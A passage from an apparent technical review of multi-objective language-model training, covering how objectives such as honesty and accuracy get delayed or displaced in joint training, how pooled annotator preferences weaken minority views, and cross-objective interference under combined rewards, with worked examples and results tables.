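| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 230 | 10% | 1% |

The loss depends on the square of the distance, so it shrinks faster than the distance does. The two objectives do not conflict. Honesty is only behind, and it will get arbitrarily close to its optimum if training continues.

The delay arises because the two objectives share a learning rate. Honesty trained alone could use a learning rate of 100 and converge in one step. In joint training, any learning rate above 2 would make helpfulness overshoot by more at each step, so the steep objective limits the speed of the shallow one. Multiplying honesty's loss by 100 would also let both converge together, so an arbitrary choice of units can determine which objective is slow.

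A delay can also occur when objectives share parameters and the same setting is best for both. Vári-Kakas and colleagues give a two-parameter example in which one loss is a gentle bowl and the other is a steep circular valley. The starting losses are similar (2.08 and 2.16), but the steep loss's gradient is about eight times as large. With equal weights, training goes straight to the valley floor and then moves slowly along it, taking 1,201 steps to get within 0.01 of the shared optimum. The example uses Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so such adjustments do not always remove a delay.

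### Displacement

Now suppose that both objectives depend on one shared parameter. Helpfulness has a curvature of 9 and is best at 0, while honesty has a curvature of 1 and is best at 1. The summed loss is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 9\,\theta^2 + \tfrac12 (\theta - 1)^2$$

The gradient of the summed loss, $9\theta + (\theta - 1)$, is zero at $\theta = 0.1$, where the helpfulness loss is 0.045 and the honesty loss is 0.405. With a learning rate of 0.1, training reaches this point in one step from any starting point, and more training changes neither loss. The honesty loss remains because training settles at $\theta = 0.1$, away from honesty's own optimum at $\theta = 1$.

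If training ignored honesty and set $\theta$ to 0, the honesty loss would be 0.5, and including honesty in the sum removes only 19% of that. If training ignored helpfulness and set $\theta$ to 1, the helpfulness loss would be 4.5, and including helpfulness removes 99% of it.

Every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal, so honesty can improve only if helpfulness gets worse. Moving to 0.5, for instance, would cut the honesty loss to 0.125 and raise the helpfulness loss to 1.125. Whether that is fairer depends on where the 9 came from. If the developer considers errors in helpfulness nine times as bad, 0.1 is the right compromise. If the 9 only reflects how someone happened to scale the losses, the procedure has favoured helpfulness for no reason.

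To distinguish delay from displacement, a developer can continue the joint run without lowering the learning rate. If the honesty loss keeps falling, at least part of the shortfall was a delay. The developer can also train the same starting model on honesty alone, with a learning rate chosen for honesty. If that model does much better and the joint run has stopped improving, the difference is displacement. The joint run has to continue long enough, because a loss that falls slowly, such as by 2% per step in the delay example, can look as if it has stopped falling.

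### How a delay becomes permanent

More training fixes a delay, but developers often decide when to stop by looking at the total loss, so they may stop too soon. In the delay example, the helpfulness loss starts at 0.5 and the honesty loss at 0.005. The first step lowers the total by 99%, but a developer who stops there leaves the honesty loss at 98% of its original value.

Most training runs also reduce the learning rate as they go. Suppose that in the same example it starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each step. The learning rates then sum to only 20, even over an infinite run, so honesty never gets below 82% of its starting distance or 67% of its starting loss. Helpfulness is unaffected because it converged before the learning rate fell.

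Limited capacity can have a similar effect. Once a network has used its hidden units to lower the fast objective's loss, gradient descent will reassign them to the slow objective only if that lowers the combined loss. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) may have seen this in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, where two 8-billion-parameter models became less accurate as training shortened their answers. They suspect that the models either lacked the capacity to learn every objective or had little left to gain after pretraining, but they did not test either explanation.

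In non-convex problems, the order of learning can also determine where training ends. Suppose the helpfulness loss is $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, which is zero at both −1 and 1, and the honesty loss is $0.05(\theta - 1)^2$, which is zero only at 1. Both objectives are then satisfied at $\theta = 1$. But if training starts at −0.2, the helpfulness gradient is larger and moves $\theta$ away from 1. With small steps, training stops near −0.97, and the honesty loss rises from 0.07 to 0.19. Training on honesty alone until $\theta$ was positive, and then on both, would have reached 1. Continuing the original run does not reduce the honesty loss, so this is displacement even though the objectives are compatible.

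*Whence the Voice?* (2026) analyses a similar process in a model that learns to locate two sound sources in an image. The model selects parts of the image with a mask, which concentrates on the source whose sound and picture match better at the start. The gradient for the other source then almost disappears, so a small initial advantage can determine which source the model learns.

### When objectives level off in practice

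Lu and colleagues measured how long different objectives take to level off. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on maths problems in separate runs that each rewarded only one objective. Brevity was at its best around step 165, and clarity after step 240. They give no step for accuracy. In a joint run that adjusted the weights automatically, the weight on brevity quickly fell from a third to about a fifth while the weight on accuracy kept rising, which suggests that the model had the most left to learn about accuracy.

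The timings come from separate runs, so they show that models learn some objectives faster than others, but not that a fast objective holds back a slow one. The order in which objectives level off also depends on the model. Clarity, which here meant using words such as "first" and "second" to mark the steps, levelled off quickly in two other models. With REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, Lu and colleagues also found large differences in convergence speed between runs with identical settings, especially for brevity and clarity, but they did not see this with other methods.

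More direct evidence comes from joint training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an objective can keep much of its influence after the model has almost mastered it. Some versions of GRPO standardise each reward separately, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If seven of eight replies have the right format and four are correct, the badly formatted reply gets −2.6 for format and the other seven get 0.4, while correct replies get 1 for correctness and incorrect ones get −1. With equal weights, a correct reply in the wrong format scores −1.6, and an incorrect reply in the right format scores −0.6. Training then discourages the correct reply more than the incorrect one, although the model has far more to learn about correctness than about format.

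When Wang and colleagues reduced each reward's weight as its average approached the maximum, correctness was higher than with fixed weights in 12 of 15 comparisons. This supports the idea that objectives already near their maximum were holding correctness back. But they ran each of these configurations only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Gradient starvation

Research on features, the patterns a network uses to make predictions, found a similar problem earlier. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, the researchers altered photographs of cats and dogs so that light intensity indicated which animal was pictured. A network trained on these photographs learned to use light intensity but not features such as whiskers, which were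 still in the images.

As in DPO, examples contribute less to training once the network is confident about them. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the right answer leads. This factor is 0.5 when $m = 0$ and about 0.007 when $m = 5$. If an easy feature raises the margin to 5 by itself, the example provides about 1/75 as much gradient for learning anything else as it did at $m = 0$.

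*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned this into a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the data, and let $z_2^*$ be how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

In other words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks that sort examples into two classes, if feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the network's learning of them is linked. The definition concerns the end of training, so it describes feature 1 displacing feature 2, whereas the 2018 paper mainly described a delay.

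An experiment in the 2020 paper also points to displacement. A small network learned to separate two classes of points on a plane using both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, Adam and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. A penalty on large outputs did change it, because it stopped the network from becoming so confident from one feature.

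*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same effect in image recognition, where learning coarse patterns hinders the learning of fine ones, but notes that the 2020 paper never explicitly showed gradients shrinking during training. In another well-known experiment from 2020, networks were trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the strongest components of such networks generally do respond to the photograph.

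More data may also help. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that networks move from simple features to complex ones once there is enough data for the better predictions to justify the extra complexity. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first and have no bias toward simplicity itself. If so, developers could change the order of learning by changing the data.

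Gradient starvation applies to objectives only if they share a loss. If honesty has its own preference pairs, the loss on those pairs stays high until the model learns to rank them, no matter how helpful it has become. But if annotators give one overall verdict on each pair, and the more helpful reply is usually also the more honest one, the model can rank most pairs by helpfulness alone. This leaves little gradient for learning about honesty.

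### Rare classes

A classifier can be slow to learn a class because the class is rare, even when there is no easier feature to learn. Suppose that 99% of examples belong to class A and 1% to class B, and that a classifier starts by giving each class a probability of 50%. It can lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.06 by giving class A a probability of 99% for every example, without learning to tell the classes apart. This raises the loss on class B from 0.69 to 4.6.

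The imbalance then partly corrects itself. Each example of class B now contributes about 99 times as much gradient as each example of class A, which offsets class A having 99 times as many examples. The classifier can still learn what distinguishes the classes, so the damage to class B is at first only a delay. The damage becomes permanent if a developer stops training early because the average loss has already fallen by 92%.

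Repeating the difficult examples can shorten such delays. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes training a small model briefly to find the examples whose loss falls early, then including the remaining, harder examples more often when training the full model. This evened out the speeds of learning and lowered the loss on new data. However, the method treats all difficult examples alike, even though some may be difficult only because their labels are wrong.

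### Objectives that take longer to evaluate

An objective can also fall behind because it takes longer to measure. This problem is familiar in evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the best. *Heterogeneous Objectives* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2021) considers problems in which one objective needs a laboratory experiment and another needs only a quick calculation. If a search can evaluate $\lambda$ candidates at once and has $B$ time steps, an objective that takes one step can be evaluated $\lambda B$ times, while one that takes $k$ steps can be evaluated only $\lambda \lfloor B/k \rfloor$ times. With $\lambda = 10$, $B = 100$ and $k = 10$, the faster objective gets 1,000 evaluations and the slower one gets 100.

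The simplest solution is to wait for the slow objective every time. Allmendinger and Knowles note that this avoids bias towards fast objectives but leaves many possible evaluations unused. A search can instead optimise the fast objective first and check the slow one near the end, which works well when the two strongly agree. Interleaving, which uses the waiting time to explore the fast objective, generally works best. A small difference in speed sometimes even helped the search reach solutions it would otherwise have missed.

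In *Alleviating Search Bias in Bayesian Evolutionary Optimization with Many Heterogeneous Objectives*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of uneven evaluation times by treating some objectives in standard test problems as slower than others. Most problems were harder when one of three objectives could be evaluated nine times as often as each of the others than when two could be evaluated five times as often as the third. In one problem, an existing method found only parts of the Pareto front, mostly near its two ends. In their survey of fairness in multi-objective optimisation, Yu and colleagues warn that solutions confined to a small part of the front may satisfy only some of the people involved, and they list unequal evaluation times as an open fairness problem.

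To counteract the bias, Wang and colleagues penalised the fast objectives when choosing which candidates to evaluate next, and gradually removed the penalty during the search. When the fast objectives could be evaluated five times as often as the slow one, their method did significantly better than a method that waits for the slow one on 27 of 48 test problems, and significantly worse on 5. The waiting method evaluated every objective equally often, so equal numbers of evaluations did not give the best results. Part of the advantage probably came from the extra data on the fast objectives, which only the new method had.

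## How pooling preference data weakens minority preferences

An objective can also lose out before training starts, if annotators disagree and a developer pools their comparisons into one dataset.

### From a share of the data to a share of the replies

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and each annotator compares the two once. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference as a weighted sum:

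$$p(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(A \succ B)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the comparisons, and $p_u$ is the probability that its members pick A. The sum is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$, so a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the data perfectly gives A a reward $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the alternative's.

At this stage the reward model still reflects the 30%. They can disappear when RLHF trains a language model on the reward. The formula for the ideal policy, which DPO also relies on, gives the odds of the two answers:

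$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Starting model's split (A/B) | KL penalty $\beta$ | Trained model's split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 70/30 |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 84/16 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 99.98/0.02 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 95/5 |
| 10/90 | 1 | 21/79 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. The size of the penalty therefore affects how often the minority's answer appears.

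*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and points out that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. The trained model matches the annotators' preferences only if the penalty is 1 and the starting model gives the competing replies equal probability. Real starting models favor some replies over others. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one of them nearly all the probability. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because each extra word makes a reply less probable.

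Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied replies, so that the optimal policy matches the reward model's preferences. This produced unreadable text when applied directly to a small model, so they restricted the bonus to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on the smaller model.

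A 70/30 split isn't always the right target. It gives every annotator equal say in Caiata and colleagues' sense, but a randomly chosen annotator then gets their preferred answer only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if the model always answers A. And if A is correct and B is a mistake, there is no reason to give B at all.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how much they prefer it. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of users get a reward of 0.5 from one reply and 1 from another. The other 10% also get 0.5 from the first reply, but they find the second offensive and get −10 from it. The first reply has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority picks the second reply 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the second reply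 wins 56% of all comparisons and DPO favours it. Changing the −10 to −1,000 would barely affect that 56%.

Pooled comparisons also don't show whether annotators fall into separate groups. A 70/30 split in favour of option A could come from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from one group whose members each pick A 70% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise comparisons alone can be insufficient to tell such groups apart, and that developers may need richer feedback, such as three-way choices. Recording who made each comparison also helps, because the choices of an annotator who judges many pairs form a recognisable pattern.

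### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues proved a limit on how well one reward model can fit groups that disagree. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters that best fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that best fit group $u$. Then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

$D$ is a bound on the size of the features that describe a reply, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. If the split is 90/10, the minimum error is nine times as large for the smaller group. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this error, because the result holds even with unlimited data. A second theorem extends the limit to the trained language model, where the minimum loss also grows as the KL penalty shrinks.

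They call this an impossibility result, but it shows only that one reward model cannot fit two groups that disagree. It doesn't imply that a single language model must neglect the smaller group, although such a model will usually serve at least one group less well than a model trained for that group alone.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore learn a reward $r_u$ for each group and train one language model to raise the lowest:

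$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

To find the groups, the algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators' choices and repeats both steps until convergence. In tests with two groups of simulated annotators, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The second stage trains the language model. Each round computes every group's average reward and makes one reinforcement learning update for the group with the lowest.

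To measure the effect of pooling, they had GPT-4 play annotators with two conflicting sets of preferences, and trained a single reward model on different mixtures:

| Ratio of annotators | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

This is good evidence that a group's share matters, because the ratio changed while the two sets of preferences stayed the same. Most of the damage had happened by a ratio of 2:1. At 10:1, the model ranked more than half of the smaller group's pairs incorrectly.

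The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On three pairs of conflicting preferences, the MaxMin model beat the starting model 56–60% of the time by the second group's standards, while models trained on 10:1 data did so 45–46% of the time. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the annotators behind MaxMin's reward models as evenly split, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary RLHF on 1:1 data, which scored 52–54%. Against that baseline, two of MaxMin's three gains were 3 points or less, on a test of only 50 prompts. The first group lost nothing in any of these 1:1 comparisons.

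### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's own comparisons, so a small group gets an unreliable model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin came close to treating the groups equally. In their alternative, the groups share part of the reward model:

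$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

The matrix $B$ describes traits that people may value, such as brevity or correctness, and is learned from everyone's data. Only the short list of weights $w_u$ is specific to group $u$.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and maths problems. With a 1% minority, the shared model raised the minority's average score on film reviews from 0.59 to 0.69; training on the true rewards gave 0.81. On maths problems, the shared model did better when the minority supplied 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, but worse at 15% and 20%. Sharing probably helps a group until it has enough data of its own. But the results are noisy, since MaxMin scored 0.24 with a 1% minority and only 0.14 with a 5% one. The researchers also designed the groups to have a trait in common, which suits their method. *PAFO* (2026) instead trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons,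 then fine-tunes a copy on each minority's.

Some disagreements disappear if the model can give different people different replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes a user's groups into account. They measure distortion, the benefit a group would get from its best fixed mix of replies divided by the benefit it actually gets. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they reduced distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. Small groups remain harder to serve because the guarantee depends on how many comparisons come from each group. The same guarantee requires ten times as many comparisons across all users for a group with 1% of the users as for a group with 10%. This approach suits disagreements about coffee better than disagreements about which dangerous requests a model should refuse,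 because replies given to one group can harm another.

### Between the average and the minimum

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) notes that averaging rewards across groups neglects the worst-served group, while raising only the lowest reward ignores the other groups and can lower overall performance. Its method keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward, scaled from 0 to 1, and gives each group a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are about 12% and 88%. On opinion-survey questions, this method improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over averaging.

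Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, consider groups that agree about how helpful or harmless a reply is but disagree about how much each quality matters. They combine the objectives' rewards $r_i$ into one reward for each group $n$ with a weighted $p$-norm:

$$r^{(n)} = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^{(n)}\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

At $p = 1$ this is a weighted average, and it approaches the lowest reward as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. Suppose one reply scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, another scores 0.6 for both, and the weights are equal. At $p = 1$ the uneven reply scores higher, at 0.625 against 0.6. At $p = 0.5$ its score falls to 0.56, below the balanced reply's 0.6. Each group can have its own weights and its own $p$.

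This $p$-norm works across objectives, within one group. To combine groups, Xiong and Singh give each group a target, the set of reward combinations it would accept, and measure the distance $d_n$ from the model's average rewards to that set. One option, which they call consensus, moves the model towards combinations that every group accepts. The other minimises a second norm, which they call malfare:

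$$\Big(\sum_n \zeta_n\, (d_n^2)^{q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1$$

If the weights $\zeta_n$ are the groups' shares of the population, the majority keeps its advantage at $q = 1$ but has less of it at larger $q$. This is because the formula in effect multiplies each squared distance by $\zeta_n^{1/q}$. For a group with a 10% share, this factor is 0.1 at $q = 1$ and 0.79 at $q = 10$.

Optimising such a formula directly takes a lot of computation, so Xiong and Singh solve a series of ordinary weighted sums, shifting the weights after each one towards the nearest acceptable combination. In tests of the consensus option with two groups, their method came closer to the target than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in 7 of 10 settings. Xiong and Singh wrote the groups' targets themselves, so the results show how well the method optimises, not whether real groups would be satisfied.

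### An experiment with separate reward models

Gopinadh and colleagues, who describe pooling as a failure of procedural fairness, tested a simpler remedy. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. An algorithm sorted the data into three clusters, which matched the true groups only moderately well. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

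| Group, as labelled in the paper | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling shifts training towards the majority. But no group was a majority. Each group had 20 raters, and each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, so every group supplied between 31% and 37% of the comparisons. These small differences in share cannot explain much of the gap.

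The pooled model's accuracy of 46.9% is also suspiciously low, since guessing would get 50% on a choice between two replies. With three groups, at least two must favour the same reply in any pair. If raters follow their group's taste 80–85% of the time, as the reported consistency suggests, always picking the reply that most groups favour would be right at least 60% of the time. Averaging alone therefore cannot explain the result. The pooled model may have learned badly because it had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons. But the separate models each had even fewer comparisons and still did much better, which suggests that conflicting labels caused part of the pooled model's low accuracy.

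The improvement in overall accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between groups could be, because the test set contained only about 80 comparisons per group. The group that the pooled model served best also became the worst served. This may not matter much, since all three groups gained, but the size of the gap alone does not show the reversal. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a language model on any of these rewards, so the experiment cannot show how the replies would have changed.

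*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, using a dataset of people's judgements about the safety of conversations. It defines 13 groups, some of them overlapping, by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the human panels came from the whole pool. One of them also passed in every group, but the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Thirteen tests give a model more chances to fail than one, but all three failures were in the same group, so chance seems a less likely explanation.

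### Few people or little data

The term "minority objective" covers both a preference that few annotators hold and a goal that few examples illustrate. Suppose 10% of annotators want more cautious replies than the rest do. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions leaves their influence at 10%. But if all annotators agree about honesty and only 1% of the comparisons test it, ten times as much data provides ten times as many examples of honesty, which should make the reward model better at recognising it.

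The two problems also have different remedies. Separate reward models help the cautious annotators because the majority's labels no longer outweigh theirs. Separating the honesty data may do harm, because a model trained only on those few examples cannot learn what a good reply looks like from the rest of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues' results show that a group can have both problems at once.

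Only the cautious annotators could have a complaint about being outvoted, and whether they do depends on why the developer consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgement, concern about representing them is misplaced. If they supply evidence, leaving out a group can lose information and can wrong its members by excluding them from a shared judgement about the facts. If they have authority over how the model should behave, the fairness of the procedure depends directly on representing them. Some people also think that a small group should have more influence than its numbers would give it. On that view, even a perfect 70/30 split could be unfair to the 30%.

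## Why training on combined rewards can degrade the harder objective

Pooling can erase a preference before training starts, but even separate, accurate rewards do not guarantee that every objective improves. Reinforcement learning usually adds the rewards into one score and trains the model to raise it, and that score can rise while one of the rewards falls. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* and offer a theory of when it happens.

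### A test for interference

The test for interference tracks each objective's score on unseen problems during a run. An objective suffers interference if its score falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered, and by more than the usual fluctuation between evaluations, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. The threshold is 15% because runs that rewarded accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, while comparable runs with three objectives lost 23–45%.

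The test compares an objective's score with its peak in the same run, not with its starting score or the score from training on that objective alone. It can therefore flag an objective that has improved a great deal overall. It also misses an objective that joint training held back from the beginning if its score never declined.

### The covariance law

Take a single prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$, let $r_m(y)$ be the reward for objective $m$, and let $s(y) = \sum_j \lambda_j r_j(y)$ be the combined score, with weights $\lambda_j$. Lu and Jiang consider an ideal training step, which raises the average score while a KL penalty keeps the new model close to the current one. The solution has the same form as the ideal policy in RLHF:

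$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. If it is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$. Writing $\bar{s}$ for the average score gives

$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

Replies that score above average gain probability, and the others lose it. Multiplying by $r_m(y)$ and adding up over all replies gives the change in the objective's average reward:

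$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2)$$

The last term is negligible for small steps. The covariance is positive if replies with a high reward for objective $m$ also tend to have a high combined score. With many prompts, the law uses the average covariance across prompts.

Since the score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \lambda_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

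The first part is never negative, so an objective's own weight never lowers it. The objective falls only if the other rewards are higher for replies that do badly on it, by enough to outweigh the first part.

For a pass-or-fail objective that the model meets with probability $q$, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = q(1-q)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{pass}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{fail}]\big)$$

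The objective improves if the replies that pass have a higher combined score, on average, than the replies that fail. The factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero when the model rarely passes, so a hard objective can improve very slowly even if its covariance with the combined score is positive.

GRPO and similar methods also clip large updates, which removes the influence of some words. Lu and Jiang prove that if clipping removes little of the update, an objective with a comfortable margin still does not decrease, to first order.

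### A long correct answer and a short wrong one

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a maths problem, each half the time. The long answer is correct and the short one is wrong. The developer puts a weight of 1/3 on accuracy and 2/3 on brevity, so the long answer scores 1/3 and the short one 2/3. The covariance for accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\right) \approx -0.083$$

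Accuracy must fall. With $\eta = 1$, one step lowers it from 50% to 41.7%, almost exactly as the law predicts. Ten steps lower it to about 3% but raise the combined score from 0.50 to 0.66, so the run succeeds by the developer's own measure.

With only two answers, accuracy and brevity cannot both improve. They can if the model gives each of those answers 45% of the time and a short, correct answer 10% of the time. The covariance for accuracy is still negative at first (−0.053), and accuracy falls from 55% to 49% in two steps. But the short, correct answer has the highest score, so its probability keeps growing, and accuracy reaches 86% after ten steps. The law describes a single step, and the sign of the covariance can change as training changes the model.

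In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues apply a related idea to the training data. They use reward models to identify samples that should improve every objective, and prove that a sample reduces conflict exactly when it meets their criterion.

### The scale of the rewards

As with losses, the units of a reward affect its influence as much as its weight does. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that under GRPO, a reward's variance affects its influence on the update, and proposes standardising each reward before summing. With $K$ objectives, each reward then has a correlation of roughly $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the training signal, and changing a reward's units has no effect.

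*GDPO* (2026) also standardises the rewards separately, because standardising only their sum loses information. For example, in a group of two replies, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same signal as totals of 0 and 2, so a reply that meets both objectives gets no more credit than a reply that meets one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the number GRPO divides by depends on the variances and covariances of all the rewards. In its example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total, so it largely determines the size of the update, although the relative weights stay the same.

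Lu and Jiang kept all their rewards between 0 and 1, so large differences in scale cannot explain their results.

### Nine ways to weight the objectives

The experiments involved training nine language models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion, and used six datasets in all. Each dataset had a main task and one or two other objectives. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, all three rewards were pass-or-fail. Accuracy required the right final answer, clarity required visible steps and a marked final answer, and conciseness required an answer shorter than the average of all training answers so far. The length to beat therefore shrinks as the answers get shorter, which probably makes interference worse than a fixed limit would.

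The full comparison on MATH-500 covered three small models, each trained separately with nine existing weighting methods and with COVER, the paper's own method. Of these 30 runs, 19 met the test for interference, and accuracy was the objective that declined in all 19. On the two Qwen2.5 models, every existing method except PAMA lost at least 0.10 from its peak accuracy. MGDA lost the most, at 0.42.

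On IFEval, a dataset of instructions with constraints that software can check, the main objective was to follow those constraints. The table gives the final scores of a small Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | How it combines the objectives | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Keeps equal weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | Favours objectives with long gradients that agree with the others | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
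| Lagrangian | Maximises one objective and sets targets for the rest | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Tchebycheff | Favours objectives furthest below their best reward | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | Adapts MGDA to language models | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Looks for an update that improves every objective | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Evens out training speeds | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | Treats the update as a bargain between objectives | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
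| FAMO | Tries to lower every loss at a similar rate | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

With equal weights, helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value while constraint following gained 0.19. The fall in helpfulness is only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 0.03. Helpfulness was also measured only by word count, with full marks at 150 words, so the fall is weak evidence that the replies became less useful. MGDA raised both helpfulness and constraint following on this dataset but did poorly on MATH-500, and none of the nine methods did well on both datasets.

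Two other datasets had larger declines under equal weights. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.57 to 0.42 as the programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens (words or pieces of words). In news summaries, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The safety dataset had no interference, but its harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, so the experiments do not test the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

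### Joint training or unstable training

Accuracy on MATH-500 might have fallen because reinforcement learning is unstable, rather than because of the other objectives. To test this, Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each objective alone, with three runs per objective.

| Rewarded objectives | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
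| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when it was the only training objective and 0.141 when the other objectives were included, so instability explains less than half of the larger drop. This is good evidence that adding the other objectives hurt accuracy.

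The test for interference does not show whether the procedure treated accuracy unfairly. The developer asked for short answers and got answers less than a quarter as long. An accuracy of 0.359 may be a reasonable tradeoff for that reduction, or another method might have kept more accuracy at the same length.

### Some models improve on everything

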